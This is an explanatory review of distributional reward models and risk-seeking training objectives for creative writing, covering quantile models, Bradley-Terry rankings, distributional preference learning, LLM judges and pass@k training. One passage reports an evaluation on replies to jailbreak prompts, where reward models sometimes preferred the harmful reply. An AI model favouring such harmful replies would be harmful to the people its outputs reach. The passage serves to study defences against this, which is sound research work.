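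Suppose one component perfectly describes story B's detractors, who gave 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and another perfectly describes its admirers, who gave 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10. Averaging the two components' quantiles with equal weights gives 5.5, 5.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 7. The mean is still 6.2, but the standard deviation drops from 3.46 to 0.6, and the delight probability at a threshold of 9 drops from 0.5 to 0.

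The averaging in the Quantile Reward Model may be justified because its components are attributes rather than groups of readers. If each reader's overall rating is a weighted sum of their attribute ratings, the formula gives the right distribution when the readers who rate a text highest on one attribute also rate it highest on all the others. Tastes in fiction often don't follow this pattern. Suppose half the readers give a story 1 for humor and 0 for tenderness, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every reader's overall rating is 0.5. But each attribute's ratings are split evenly between 0 and 1, and averaging their quantile functions preserves that split, so the formula predicts a disagreement about the overall rating that doesn't exist.

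A developer would get a real mixture by averaging the cumulative distributions, F(t) = Σₘ g_m · F_m(t), and reading the quantiles from the result. The developer would need to know how the same readers rated several attributes to model weighted sums properly. Both methods leave the mean unchanged, so a benchmark that uses only the mean cannot detect the error.

### Disagreement among readers or differences among texts?

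Dorka presents the predicted distribution as a representation of diverse human values. But Dorka did not train the model on conflicting ratings of the same answer, and leaves that to future work. Ten of the 19 attributes come from UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, two datasets scored by language models.

A reward model can be trained with the pinball loss even when every text has only one rating, but it then learns how ratings vary across texts with similar features. Imagine 1,000 lighthouse stories that the backbone can't tell apart. Each has one rating, which is a 9 for half the stories and a 3 for the other half. Every story might divide readers evenly, or 500 stories might be good and 500 poor. The training data and the predicted quantiles are the same in both cases. If the stories do differ in quality, a policy that maximizes the 0.9 quantile would receive the score of a good lighthouse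 story even when it writes a poor one.

A second rating for each story would make it possible to tell disagreement among readers from differences between stories. Half the average squared difference between two readers' ratings of the same text estimates the variance among readers. This estimate is 0 if the stories differ in quality but readers agree on each one. If every story divides readers evenly, half the pairs differ by 6 points and the estimate is 9, the full variance. One rating per text is enough only if the features capture all the differences between texts that affect ratings and readers are assigned to texts at random.

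*Z-Reward* (2026) trains a reward model for generated images on data that usually has one human score per image. It therefore describes the predicted distribution as the model's uncertainty between neighboring scores, not as an observed distribution of annotators' scores.

### Newer distributional models

Wang and colleagues replaced the quantile regressions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a set of attribute scores. Running it 32 times on one answer gives 32 samples from the predicted distribution. The method needs no preset bins or quantile levels, and its quantiles cannot cross. It averaged 66.2 across the six scores, compared with 64.1 for the newer Quantile Reward Model. Their model used Llama 3 and the quantile model used Llama 3.1, although the researchers describe the comparison as using the same data and backbone.

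Their more useful test compared the predictions with repeated human ratings of chatbot answers on a 0-to-4 scale. Raters differed by at least two points on helpfulness for 43% of the answers. The average earth mover's distance between predicted and actual helpfulness ratings was 0.80, versus 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same histogram for every answer. Better predictions of each answer's average would also shorten the distance, so this result alone doesn't show that the model predicts the spread well. For correctness, the fixed histogram was closer to the actual ratings than the model's predictions were on two of the three distance measures.

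Wang and colleagues also counted how often the predictions fell into separate clusters. This happened for 38% of answers whose ratings were within one point of each other, and for 63% of answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings. The model therefore detects some disagreement, even though it trained on much the same data as Dorka's. But a risk-seeking policy could exploit the clusters it mistakenly predicts when raters nearly agree.

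So far the researchers have used the spread only to avoid risk. They chose among 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions, and ranking the answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations raised accuracy from 57.64% to 57.80%.

A developer can also get a distribution by asking a language model to judge a text and reading the probability it assigns to each digit of the rating scale. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with several judges and gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities are spread out or have two peaks. That is sensible if the spread means the judge is unsure, but if it reflected real disagreement about a story like B, the rule would discount that disagreement. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) instead fits the probabilities of frozen judges to the ratings of several human annotators, which at least gives the spread a human target. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*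 (2025) is a different kind of method despite its name, because its quantiles rank a text among other outputs for the same prompt.

### How many raters does a tail need?

A high quantile takes more ratings to measure than a mean. For a large number n of ratings, the standard error of a sample quantile is about √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(Q(τ)), where Q(τ) is the τ quantile and f is the density of ratings. Few ratings lie near a high quantile, so f(Q(τ)) is small and the error is large. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the 0.9 quantile has 1.71 times the standard error of the mean, so it needs about 2.9 times as many ratings for the same precision. The 0.95 quantile needs about 4.5 times as many, and the mean of the top 20% of ratings needs about 2.3 times as many.

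The standard error of a delight probability p estimated from n readers is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 20% of all readers would love a story, a panel of ten gives a standard error of 0.13, and there is an 11% chance that nobody on the panel loves it. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 64 readers. Very small panels also can't separate one high quantile from another. With five ratings, the 0.9 and 0.99 quantiles are both the highest rating.

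Several datasets have enough ratings to study tails in text, and most of them contain jokes:

- *Federated Learning for Personalized Humor Recognition* (2020) describes 15,095 news headlines edited to be funny, with five raters each. One headline received 0, 1, 3, 3 and 3 on a 0-to-3 scale, and the original dataset reduced these to an average of 2.0, although three of the five raters gave it the top score.
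- *CleanComedy* (2024) provides 1,000 jokes in each of two languages, also with five raters each, and publishes the individual scores.
- *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) analyzes 10,000 texts with about 20 ratings each, including texts that aren't meant to be funny.
- *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) draws on more than 114 million ratings of 1.5 million captions from The New Yorker's cartoon contest, but uses only the average for each caption.
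- *SimBench* (2025) includes 136 jokes from the Jester website, with an average of 779 ratings each.

The last column of the table shows how precisely each panel would measure a delight probability of 0.2.

| Texts | Number of texts | Ratings per text | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited headlines | 15,095 | 5 | 0.18 |
| CleanComedy jokes | 1,000 per language | 5 | 0.18 |
| Humorous and other short texts | 10,000 | about 20 | 0.09 |
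| Responses to open-ended prompts | 750 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Cartoon captions | 1.5 million | about 76 | 0.05 |
| Jester jokes | 136 | about 779 | 0.01 |

Jiang and colleagues collected the open-ended responses, which are the closest to general creative writing. They used the ratings of these responses to test reward models that output a single score, and found that the scores tracked the average human rating less well for responses that divided raters. Part of that drop may be statistical, because responses with widely spread ratings tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and a narrower range of averages lowers the correlation.

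A reward model doesn't need a precise histogram of ratings for every training text, because it can learn from patterns shared by many texts. A developer with a fixed budget could collect two ratings for most texts, which is enough to separate disagreement between raters from differences in quality, and collect 25 or more ratings per text only for a smaller test set. Even a test set of 750 short stories would take 6,250 hours of reading if each story took 20 minutes to read and received 25 ratings.

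## Do pairwise preferences reveal how much readers disagree?

Two readers who rate a story 10 and 8 may both prefer it to the same alternative, and a dataset of comparisons would then record the same choice for both. Most preference data consists of pairwise choices, which contain some information about how much readers disagree but almost none about how strongly anyone likes a text.

### What a Bradley-Terry model learns from a divided audience

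Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when developers pool comparisons from people with different tastes, a Bradley-Terry model ranks texts by Borda count, a rule better known as a voting method. A text's Borda count is its average win rate against the other texts:

BC(a) = average over texts b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each text any score. Under those conditions, training stops when each text's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A text with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking texts by score is the same as ranking them by actual wins.

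Stories A, B and C from earlier show the effect once we specify which reader gave which rating. Suppose C's two fans are among B's five detractors and both rated A 7. Suppose also that the reader who gave A its only 6 gave C a 5. Then no reader is indifferent between any two stories.

| Story | Mean rating | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
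| A | 7.0 | – | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| B | 6.2 | 50% | – | 50% | 50% |
| C | 6.4 | 20% | 50% | – | 35% |

C has a higher mean than B but a lower average win rate, so Bradley-Terry training ranks it last. The fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. These scores reproduce the average win rates but not the results for individual pairs. They predict that A beats B 60% of the time and C 70%, when the true figures are 50% and 80%.

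C's mean is above B's only because two readers gave C a 10. If both had given it an 8, C's mean would fall from 6.4 to 6.0, its top-20% mean from 10 to 8, and its delight probability at a threshold of 9 from 0.2 to 0. Every comparison would stay the same, though, because the two readers would still prefer C to A and B, and comparisons don't record how strongly.

Bradley-Terry training can fail to rank an option first even when a majority strongly prefers it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option X at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values Z at 2. X has the highest mean value, 6.0, against 2.8 for Y and 2.0 for Z, and it wins 60% of its comparisons with each of them. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, which raises Y's average win rate to 65%, so Bradley-Terry training ranks Y above X.

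Borda counts also depend on which other stories are in the dataset. Suppose a developer adds a dull story that all ten readers rate 4. C beats it every time, while B beats it only about half the time because five readers rate B 4 or lower. C's average win rate rises to 57% and B's to only 52%, so C overtakes B even though nobody has changed their mind about either story. Adding weak drafts to the training data therefore favors stories that nobody dislikes.

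Intense liking adds little to a text's Borda count because the count equals the text's average percentile across readers. A reader's percentile for a text is the share of all texts that the reader likes less, counting ties as half. If a reader's ratings follow a normal distribution, a story one standard deviation above that reader's average is at the 84th percentile. Improving a story from average to that level gains 34 percentile points, but improving it from two standard deviations above average to three gains only about 2. Training on these scores therefore gives a policy very little extra reward for turning a story that someone likes a lot into that person's favorite. The scores underweight intense dislike in the same way.

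One advantage of percentiles over average ratings is that they remove differences in how readers use the scale, because each reader's judgments are relative to that reader's other judgments. Giving strong feelings less weight can be good or bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content. But they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

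The Borda count gives the same order as the mean if every text's ratings vary around its own mean in the same way and independently of the other texts' ratings. No text is then more divisive than another, so ranking by a high quantile or an upper-tail mean would also give the same order. Bradley-Terry scores are therefore guaranteed to agree with the mean only when accounting for the spread of ratings would not change the ranking.

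### Why more comparisons don't solve the problem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of mean ratings from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two texts, one of which every reader rates 0. If half the readers rate the other text 3 and half rate it −1, its mean is 1. If half rate it 1 and half rate it −3, its mean is −1. It wins half its comparisons in both cases, so any method must rank the two texts the same way in both, and that ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

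The order of the upper tails is just as hard to recover. Suppose half of all readers prefer story P to story Q, and the other half prefer Q. Two very different sets of ratings fit this result:

| | P's supporters | Q's supporters | Higher upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| P has the passionate readers | P 9, Q 5 | P 3, Q 6 | P |
| Q has the passionate readers | P 6, Q 5 | P 3, Q 9 | Q |

Changing a reader's ratings doesn't affect any pairwise comparison as long as their order stays the same. A developer who wants to train on an upper tail of the ratings therefore needs some measure of how strongly readers feel, or has to assume something about the shape of the rating distributions.

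Comparisons can still indicate that a text is divisive. Story B wins about half the time against A, C and the dull story. If readers agreed that B was middling, it would lose almost every comparison with a good story and win almost every comparison with a dull one. A win rate that hardly changes with the rival's quality suggests that readers disagree, although careless or inconsistent judgments would have a similar effect.

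### Distributional Preference Learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose Distributional Preference Learning, which uses this kind of pattern to fit a distribution of scores for each text. The method has two forms.

The mean-and-variance model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a reader prefers text a to text b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

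Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for a exceeds a score drawn for b. If a's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of comparisons. If a's standard deviation is 3 instead, the prediction falls to 63%. If a text often loses to weak rivals, training can therefore account for this by raising the text's standard deviation, whereas a Bradley-Terry model could only lower its score.

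The categorical model gives each text a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Its loss is

−log [ P(u_a > u_b) + ½ P(u_a = u_b) ]

where u_a and u_b are scores drawn from the two predicted distributions. This form can represent two camps of readers, which a normal distribution cannot. To keep training stable, the researchers added a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores, so some of the predicted spread may come from the bonus and not from the data.

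Neither form avoids the limits of comparisons. In the mean-and-variance model, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data determine the spread only relative to the gaps between texts. The model also makes the upper tail a mirror image of the lower tail. The 0.9 quantile is always μ + 1.28σ and the top-20% mean is always μ + 1.40σ, so both objectives add a bonus for variance, which can reward a text for being disliked.

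Both losses also draw the two scores independently, as if different people had read the two texts, but one reader judges both. Suppose horror fans rate two horror stories 9 and 8, and everyone else rates them 3 and 2. All readers prefer the same story, so their comparisons don't show that either story is divisive. Drafts for the same prompt often share a genre or premise, so comparing them may miss the disagreements that a developer wants to find.

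Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method recovers the true distribution. They first tested it on an artificial problem where the options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 is worth a to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more is worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its mean value is still a. An ordinary preference model closely followed the Borda count, which drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, where opinions begin to divide, so it scored an option at 0.9 about the same as one at 0.4. The distributional models correctly predicted a large variance for the options above 0.8.

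### Detecting conflict and avoiding harmful replies

The main experiment used chatbot conversations. Annotators had chosen the more helpful of two replies in half of the comparisons and the more harmless in the other half. The type of prompt often gave away which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured how much of the variation in predicted scores came from differences between texts:

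r² = Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + average σ²]

A value of 1 would mean that the model predicts no disagreement about any text.

| Labels used for training | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected that the combined data mixed two criteria, without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison. The r² values are harder to interpret, since the two models give quite different ones for the same data. The conflict between the criteria was also unusually sharp, and the relabeling created part of it. Differences in literary taste are likely to be less clear-cut than a switch between two sets of instructions.

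Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the predicted spread to avoid harmful replies. They took 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply. The risk-averse versions scored each reply by the 0.01 quantile of its predicted distribution.

| Reward model trained on combined data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
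|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The two categorical rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the scoring rule. Choosing by the low quantile reduced the harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering helpfulness accuracy. Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means, so the benefit came from risk aversion, not from better predictions overall.

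This evidence covers only the lower tail, and the researchers did not use the scores to train a chatbot. They illustrate the method with a request for an article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful reply both a higher mean and a higher variance than the safe one, so a high quantile would have favored the harmful reply by a wider margin than the mean did. In fiction, a high predicted variance might indicate a story with devoted fans, but the experiment did not test whether the predicted upper tail corresponds to people who love a text.

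### How well do reward models predict literary preference?

A model that can't predict which of two stories most readers prefer is unlikely to predict how much their opinions vary, which is subtler. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the upvotes in each pair had to differ by at least 25%. The preferred story also had to be the newer one, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about as often as the shorter one.

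After training on 43,827 pairs, the best reward models picked the preferred story in 78% of 2,480 test pairs. The best general-purpose language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73% without special training, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Careful filtering of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A small model trained on about a million pairs without length balancing scored only 70% and strongly favored longer stories.

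Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 people compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%, a modest difference given that these were the extremes of 64 stories. The pooled percentages also don't show whether readers disagreed with each other on most pairs, or mostly agreed with each other but sided with the model on some pairs and against it on others.

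Reward models built for other purposes do much worse. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres. They removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and matched the rest for length, leaving differences in creativity, style and emotional effect. Four sequence-based reward models, the standard kind that outputs a single score, averaged 52.7% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. One of the four was made for mathematics. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%.

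Ying and colleagues contrast these results with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but that figure is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the two other generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Averaged in the same way as the sequence-based models, the three generative models score about 65%. The published results may also contain an error, because two sequence-based models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

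Writing out the reasoning probably doesn't explain the gap. Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models on the same stories with and without written reasoning, and accuracy was lower with it, at 72%. The models tested in WritingPreferenceBench differ in training data as well as design. Among its general-purpose models, those that reason at length did no better than the rest.

We would learn little about divisive stories from even a perfect score on either benchmark. Ying and colleagues trained their annotators for eight hours on a shared scoring guide and kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs with similar numbers of upvotes, and acknowledge that their data reflects the consensus of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Both filters make sense for measuring accuracy, but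 they remove many of the closely contested pairs, where an upper-tail objective would differ most from a majority vote.

### Is a judge's uncertainty the same as readers' disagreement?

A language-model judge's rating probabilities describe which token the model is likely to write next, and developers don't normally train them to match the opinions of a population. If a judge gives a 30% probability to 9, that doesn't necessarily mean 30% of readers would rate the story 9. This limits the use of these probabilities as a substitute for suitable human data, which is scarce.

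*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied these probabilities on chatbot answers. To produce a single score, averaging the possible ratings, weighted by probability, was more accurate than taking the most likely rating in 92 of 120 tests. The spread of the probabilities is much less informative about how much people disagree. On 1,000 answers with several human ratings each, the rank correlation between the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution and that of the human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, no correlation exceeded 0.22.

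The spread also depends on how the developer asks for the rating. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before rating an answer on a 9-point scale, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The spread shrinks because the rating follows from the one line of reasoning the model has already written, so the drop does not mean that real readers agree more about the text.

A divided audience should produce two peaks in the scores, but on the 9-point scale the judges' distributions almost always had one. A 99-point scale produced many more peaks, mostly because the judges gave round numbers higher probabilities, not because readers fell into separate groups. With written reasoning, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 3.6% to each multiple of 5 and only 0.2% to each number next to one.

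Newer studies find a stronger connection between model outputs and human disagreement in some settings. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that on one text-labeling dataset, human annotators agreed more when a model concentrated its probability on fewer labels. The pattern held for two models but was weaker and irregular for a third. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared answers from different language models and found that the models disagreed much more on texts that people also disagreed about. Disagreement between models could therefore help a developer decide which stories to send to more readers, though neither study concerned creative writing.

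Knowing that a text divides readers is not enough to optimize the upper tail. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that a yes-or-no label has the same variance whether 20% or 80% of people say yes. A judge could therefore predict the amount of disagreement perfectly and still estimate that 80% of readers loved a story when only 20% did.

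## How can training favor a model's best outputs over its average ones?

A developer who wants a few superb drafts among many ordinary ones needs only one score per text, not a prediction of how readers will disagree, because the relevant variation is among the model's outputs. Several methods train on the upper end of the output distribution. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each sampled text, so we can compare them on one small example.

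Suppose a policy writes four drafts and a reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. Ordinary training changes the policy in the direction

∇E[r(y)] = E[A(y) · ∇log π(y)]

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction of parameter change that increases the probability of text y fastest, and A(y) is the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, calculates the advantage by comparing drafts written for the same prompt. In its simplest form, it subtracts the drafts' mean score, here 0.55, from each draft's score, which gives advantages of −0.35, −0.15, +0.05 and +0.45. Training then makes the two better drafts more likely and the two worse ones less likely.

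Subtracting a constant from every score makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The probabilities of all texts add up to 1, so a policy can't make every text more likely at once, and the effect of changing every score by the same amount cancels out over many samples. The methods below all rely on this.

### Learning only from the top share

Petersen and colleagues worked on a task where only the best output matters. Their network writes a mathematical formula one symbol at a time, and the reward is higher the better the formula fits a dataset. If the network writes a thousand poor formulas and the correct one, the search has succeeded. They therefore maximized J, the upper-tail mean over outputs. If ε is the share of outputs to learn from, the cut-off is the score Q(1 − ε), and the gradient is

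∇J = E[(r(y) − Q(1 − ε)) · ∇log π(y) given that r(y) ≥ Q(1 − ε)]

Outputs below the cut-off contribute nothing to the gradient, and the cut-off replaces the mean as the baseline. The derivation must account for changes in the cut-off as the policy changes. If p(r) is the density of scores and Q is the cut-off, then J = (1/ε) ∫ r p(r) dr, where this and the following integrals run from Q upward. Differentiating gives (1/ε) [∫ r ∇p(r) dr − Q p(Q) ∇Q]. The share of outputs above Q is always ε, so its derivative is zero and ∫ ∇p(r) dr = p(Q) ∇Q. Substituting this gives (1/ε) ∫ (r − Q) ∇p(r) dr, which is the gradient above. Because the top share has a fixed size, a new output can enter only by displacing one at the cut-off, and the gain is the difference between their scores.

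With ε = 0.5, the cut-off for the four drafts is 0.4, and their weights are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. With ε = 0.25, the cut-off rises to 0.6 and only the best draft counts, with a weight of 0.4.

Petersen and colleagues compared this gradient with the ordinary one on 12 benchmark formulas, using the same network and 100 random starts per formula. They tuned the two versions separately and let each run evaluate 2 million candidate formulas. The risk-seeking version recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary version, and did at least as well on every formula. The gap was largest on formulas such as x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, which the risk-seeking version found in all 100 runs and the ordinary version found in one.

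As expected, when the target was √x, ordinary training ended with a higher mean reward, but risk-seeking training ended with a higher mean among its top outputs, and its best formula scored higher. A third method, which repeatedly trains on the best formulas found so far, recovered 75.2%. This suggests that most of the improvement came from concentrating on the best outputs, and less from the exact form of the gradient.

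The advantage doesn't appear in every search for formulas. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Symbolic Regression for Load Modeling*, used the same gradient to model how electrical loads respond to faults in a power grid. Averaged over 18 measurements, the error was between 0.047 and 0.049 for the ordinary gradient and for all three values of ε they tried. Their method also stores its best formulas and fine-tunes them afterward, which may leave less for the gradient to improve.

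Symbolic regression also differs from writing in that nobody needs the network once the search has found the right formula, so a low average does no harm. A writing model has to keep producing texts after training, so its average quality still matters.

### Rewarding the best of several drafts

An editor who asks for four drafts and prints one cares about the score of the best draft. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) gives a general form of this objective, in which the policy is trained to maximize the expected utility of a set of k responses. In the editor's case, the utility is the highest score in the set. When every score is either 0 or 1, the expected highest score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds.

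Like the upper-tail mean, the expected maximum is a weighted average of quantiles:

E[max of k scores] = ∫ k τ^(k−1) Q(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

At k = 4, the top quarter of the distribution has 68% of the weight and the bottom half has 6%. The upper-tail mean with ε = 0.25 gives all the weight to the top quarter.

*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives a gradient for this objective by measuring what each draft adds to its group. The advantage of draft i is the maximum of all k scores minus the maximum of the other k − 1. The second term works as a baseline because it doesn't depend on draft i. Removing any draft except the best leaves the maximum unchanged, so only the best draft has a nonzero advantage, equal to its lead over the second best. The four drafts get advantages of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4.

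These are the same weights as in the risk-seeking gradient with ε = 0.25. The two objectives differ, but their updates always match when ε = 1/n for n samples, because the cut-off then falls on the second-best score. The 0.4 is on a different scale from GRPO's 0.45 because Tang and colleagues add the updates from the four drafts, whereas GRPO averages them. On GRPO's scale, 0.4 would be 1.6. A developer can correct for this with the learning rate.

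Learning from only one draft in four wastes data. Tang and colleagues offer a variant that subtracts the mean advantage, giving advantages of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.3. With four drafts, this variant optimizes three quarters of the best score plus one quarter of the second best, rather than the exact expected maximum.

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) make fuller use of each batch by drawing n samples and averaging over every subset of size k. Our four drafts form six pairs, and the average of the better score in each pair is 0.77, an estimate of the expected best of two. Each draft's weight depends on how far it beats the rest of each subset it belongs to. For pairs, the weights from worst draft to best are 0, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30, so every draft except the worst now contributes. Setting k equal to n gives weights of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 again.

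A toy problem in the same paper shows how k changes the amount of risk the best policy takes. The policy picks numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and can move only the center. The reward is the square of the number picked, up to 1, and zero for anything higher. If the policy is judged on single picks, it has to keep its center well below 1. As k grows, the best center moves closer to 1, because a pick above 1 doesn't matter if another of the k picks lands just below it.

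In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n drafts and delivers the one that a reward model scores highest. If training uses the same score and the same n, the expected maximum score over n drafts is exactly the expected score of the delivered draft. According to Tang and colleagues, the link to quality depends on the reward model, because pass@k approximates best-of-k only when that model is good.

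### What max-of-n training achieved

The published experiments used tasks with automatic checks. Tang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on programming contest problems. On held-out test problems, ordinary training solved 26.2% with one attempt, 35.1% with ten and 39.8% with 100. Pass@k training, with k = 8, solved fewer with one attempt (20.6%) but more with ten (41.7%) and 100 (51.8%), so it was better for someone who can check many answers. The differences were smaller in mathematics, where ordinary training also did well on held-out pass@4.

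Walder and Karkhanis found the same trade-off with smaller models. For Gemma 2 9B on math problems, training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. On an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, however, both measures rose, pass@1 from 2.0% to 26.7% and pass@16 from 8.2% to 44.5%. Ordinary training had stalled on these puzzles, probably because the model almost never sampled a correct answer to learn from.

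The trade-off follows from the formula for pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, one extra percentage point of success adds about 5.6 points to pass@8 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time, but only 0.06 points on one it solves half the time. Training for pass@k therefore shifts weight from half-solved problems to nearly unsolved ones. *POPE* (2026) used Walder and Karkhanis's estimator to test whether this shift would prevent gains on easy problems from reducing the model's success rate on hard ones.

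A developer can also change k during training. When Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterward, the model ended with better pass@k than under ordinary training and no loss of pass@1. If a writing model's users see only one draft, such a schedule might work better than keeping k high throughout.

The effect on the KL penalty is less clear. In math experiments by Tang and colleagues, pass@k training improved the model more for a given distance from the starting policy, which would suit a developer who penalizes that distance heavily. But it also moved the model away from that policy more slowly, so ordinary training could reach a target pass@k in fewer steps.

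### Risk-Sensitive GRPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, avoid zero weights by applying exponential utility to a policy's outputs. Their method, Risk-Sensitive GRPO, maximizes

(1/β) log E[e^(βr(y))]

This is the formula that earlier ranked stories A, B and C, with β in place of λ and with the average taken over a policy's texts instead of a story's readers. As β grows from 0, the objective moves from the mean score toward the maximum. (This β is unrelated to the KL weight κ.)

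To get the gradient, we differentiate the logarithm, which gives each text the weight e^(βr(y)) / (β E[e^(βr)]). Subtracting the constant 1/β then gives the advantage:

A(y) = (1/β) · [e^(βr(y)) / E[e^(βr)] − 1]

In training, the average over the sampled group replaces the expectation. The rest of GRPO stays the same, so the method takes only a few lines of code.

At β = 4, the exponentials for the four drafts are 2.2, 5.0, 11.0 and 54.6, with a mean of 18.2. The best draft's exponential is three times the mean, so its advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.50. The other drafts have advantages of −0.22, −0.18 and −0.10.

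| Method | Draft scored 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Updates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −0.35 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.45 | averaged |
| Risk-Sensitive GRPO, β = 2 | −0.29 | −0.19 | −0.04 | +0.52 | averaged |
| Risk-Sensitive GRPO, β = 4 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.10 | +0.50 | averaged |
| Best of 2, from 4 samples | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | added |
| Best of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | added |

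Risk-Sensitive GRPO with β = 4 makes the third draft less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO makes it more likely. A draft's advantage is positive when its score exceeds the current value of the objective. The third draft scores 0.6, which is above the ordinary mean of 0.55 but below the risk-sensitive value of 0.73. Its advantage turns negative at a β of about 1.1. When β is high enough, training therefore makes a story that is slightly better than the policy's average less likely if the same policy can sometimes write a much better one.

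With right-or-wrong scores, the method gives more weight to hard problems without ignoring easy ones. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage at β = 2 is 2.14, compared with 0.94 under ordinary GRPO. If 15 are correct, the one wrong answer gets −0.43 instead of −0.94, so the model still learns something from it. The best-of-16 gradient, however, is zero whenever two or more answers are correct. Jiang, Huang and colleagues credit their method's denser signal for its better pass@1.

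### Escaping a merely good solution

Jiang, Huang and colleagues argue that language models need risk-seeking objectives because they already strongly favor certain outputs when training starts. They illustrate this with a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action has a reward of 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated around another with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, as did risk-seeking training with β below 4. With β at 4 or above, the policy found the best action.

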